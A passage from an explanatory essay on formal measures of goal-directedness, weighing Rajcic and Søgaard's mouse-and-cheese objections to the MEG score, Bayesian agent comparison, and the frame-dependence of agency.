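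**No cheese.** The mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so wandering at random can't be distinguished from pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. But MEG, as noted earlier, is 0 for every policy in this world. All behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese, as they say, but only at the lowest possible level.

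The example is a bigger problem for the Bayesian comparison. When no move can be a mistake, the error rate has no effect, and under the agent explanation a cheese-seeker moves at random. If a mouse goes left five times and right five times, the agent explanation gives that sequence a probability of 1/1024 and a device with one context gives it 1/2772, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.73. With a coin-tossing mouse as a rival, the cheese-seeker can never become more probable than the coin-tosser.

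**The cheese-craving stone.** A stone that can't move replaces the mouse, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already deal with this case. The stone has only one possible action, so its maximum MEG score is $\ln 1 = 0$. The Bayesian comparison gives the stone's only possible behaviour a probability of 1 under both explanations, so the observer's probability stays at the prior of 1/2. The causal test finds no agent because the stone never adapts.

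**The black hole.** The mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so every policy has the same average utility and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 when the causal graph has no path from the decision to the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this covers the black hole, since a researcher could draw the mouse's move as a cause of where it ends up. But the proof needs only equal average utility across policies, which holds here however the researcher draws the graph. A researcher who distinguishes the two holes could give a policy that always goes right a score of 0.69 for the different goal of reaching the right-hand hole.

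A score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse is indifferent to black holes, since it might want to avoid them but be unable to. An experimenter could find out by removing one of the holes. MacDermott and colleagues also note that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness under their measure need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the capability score might handle the stone and the black hole better because it accounts for what the system can achieve. But in both cases the best possible result is the same as the random one, so the score is 0 divided by 0.

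Two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the causal graph then contains a cycle, so the joint probability no longer splits into one factor for each variable. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese also has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, they say. They add that methods for solving such games take exponentially longer as the number of decisions grows.

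Part of the difficulty comes from how the example is described. If the mice move at the same time, neither can react to the other's current move, and if one moves first, only the other can react. Either way, there is no cycle among the moves themselves, so MEG can treat the second mouse as part of the environment, as long as its rule is fixed.

For example, suppose mouse B always runs to the side that mouse A faces first. Mouse A turns its head away from the cheese, waits for B to go the wrong way, and then runs to the cheese and eats alone. Only this policy works, so over its two choices mouse A scores $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ toward eating alone. A researcher who left B out of the model would see no purpose in the head turn and would score A at 0.69.

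The remaining problem is that B might change its rule after A has fooled it a few times. MEG doesn't cover this mutual adaptation, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that its single-agent setting leaves something out. Kenton and colleagues allow cycles among the mechanisms for this reason, and interpret a cycle with several solutions as a game with several equilibria. Their procedure would still count the mice as a single agent in the cooperative version, where both benefit if either finds the cheese.

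### Relative to a goal, but still right or wrong

The broader argument doesn't depend on the four examples. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior choice, and calls the four choices together a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that temperature as its goal. In the same way, the right-goer scores 0 toward the cheese but 0.69 toward its final square.

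*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. It proposes looking instead at how a system processes information, and argues that agency arises only in the highest of three classes of processing.

A policy's score depends on the goal and the rival it is measured against, but once a researcher has chosen both, the score can be right or wrong. With cheese as the goal and random choice as the rival, the right-goer's score is 0, and anyone who reports 0.69 has made a mistake. Such a mistake occurred in CliffWorld, where the search missed the best utility function and returned too low a score.

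*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry that ascribing goals is only interpretation by arguing that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. It also notes that a high score shows that a system's behaviour fits the maximisation of some objective, but not that this objective is the system's own. In principle, researchers can also check an interpretation against a system's internal workings with the consistency test from *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*.

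An interpretation also commits an observer to predictions. Someone who says that the right-goer wants cheese will predict the wrong move the first time the cheese is on the left. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that "how goal-directed is this mouse?" has no answer until someone names the goals and the rivals, and the right-goer's row of scores is good evidence for this. But some choices of goals and rivals are better than others, because they predict what the mouse does next. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could become a formal principle for choosing a frame, but they say it is still unclear which principles are defensible.

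*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* treats the critique as a reason to examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. This adds evidence, but the results still depend on the researcher's choices, since a probe trained to find the goal square can't reveal other goals the researcher didn't consider.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. But they recommend simulating several agents in a realistic environment and watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first defining a goal. They note that the simulations could become outdated as people use AI systems in new ways. Their proposal also has the problem they find in the measures, because someone has to decide what counts as persistence.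 For example, a mouse that keeps stepping to the right is persistent to an observer interested in the right-hand square but stuck to one interested in the cheese.
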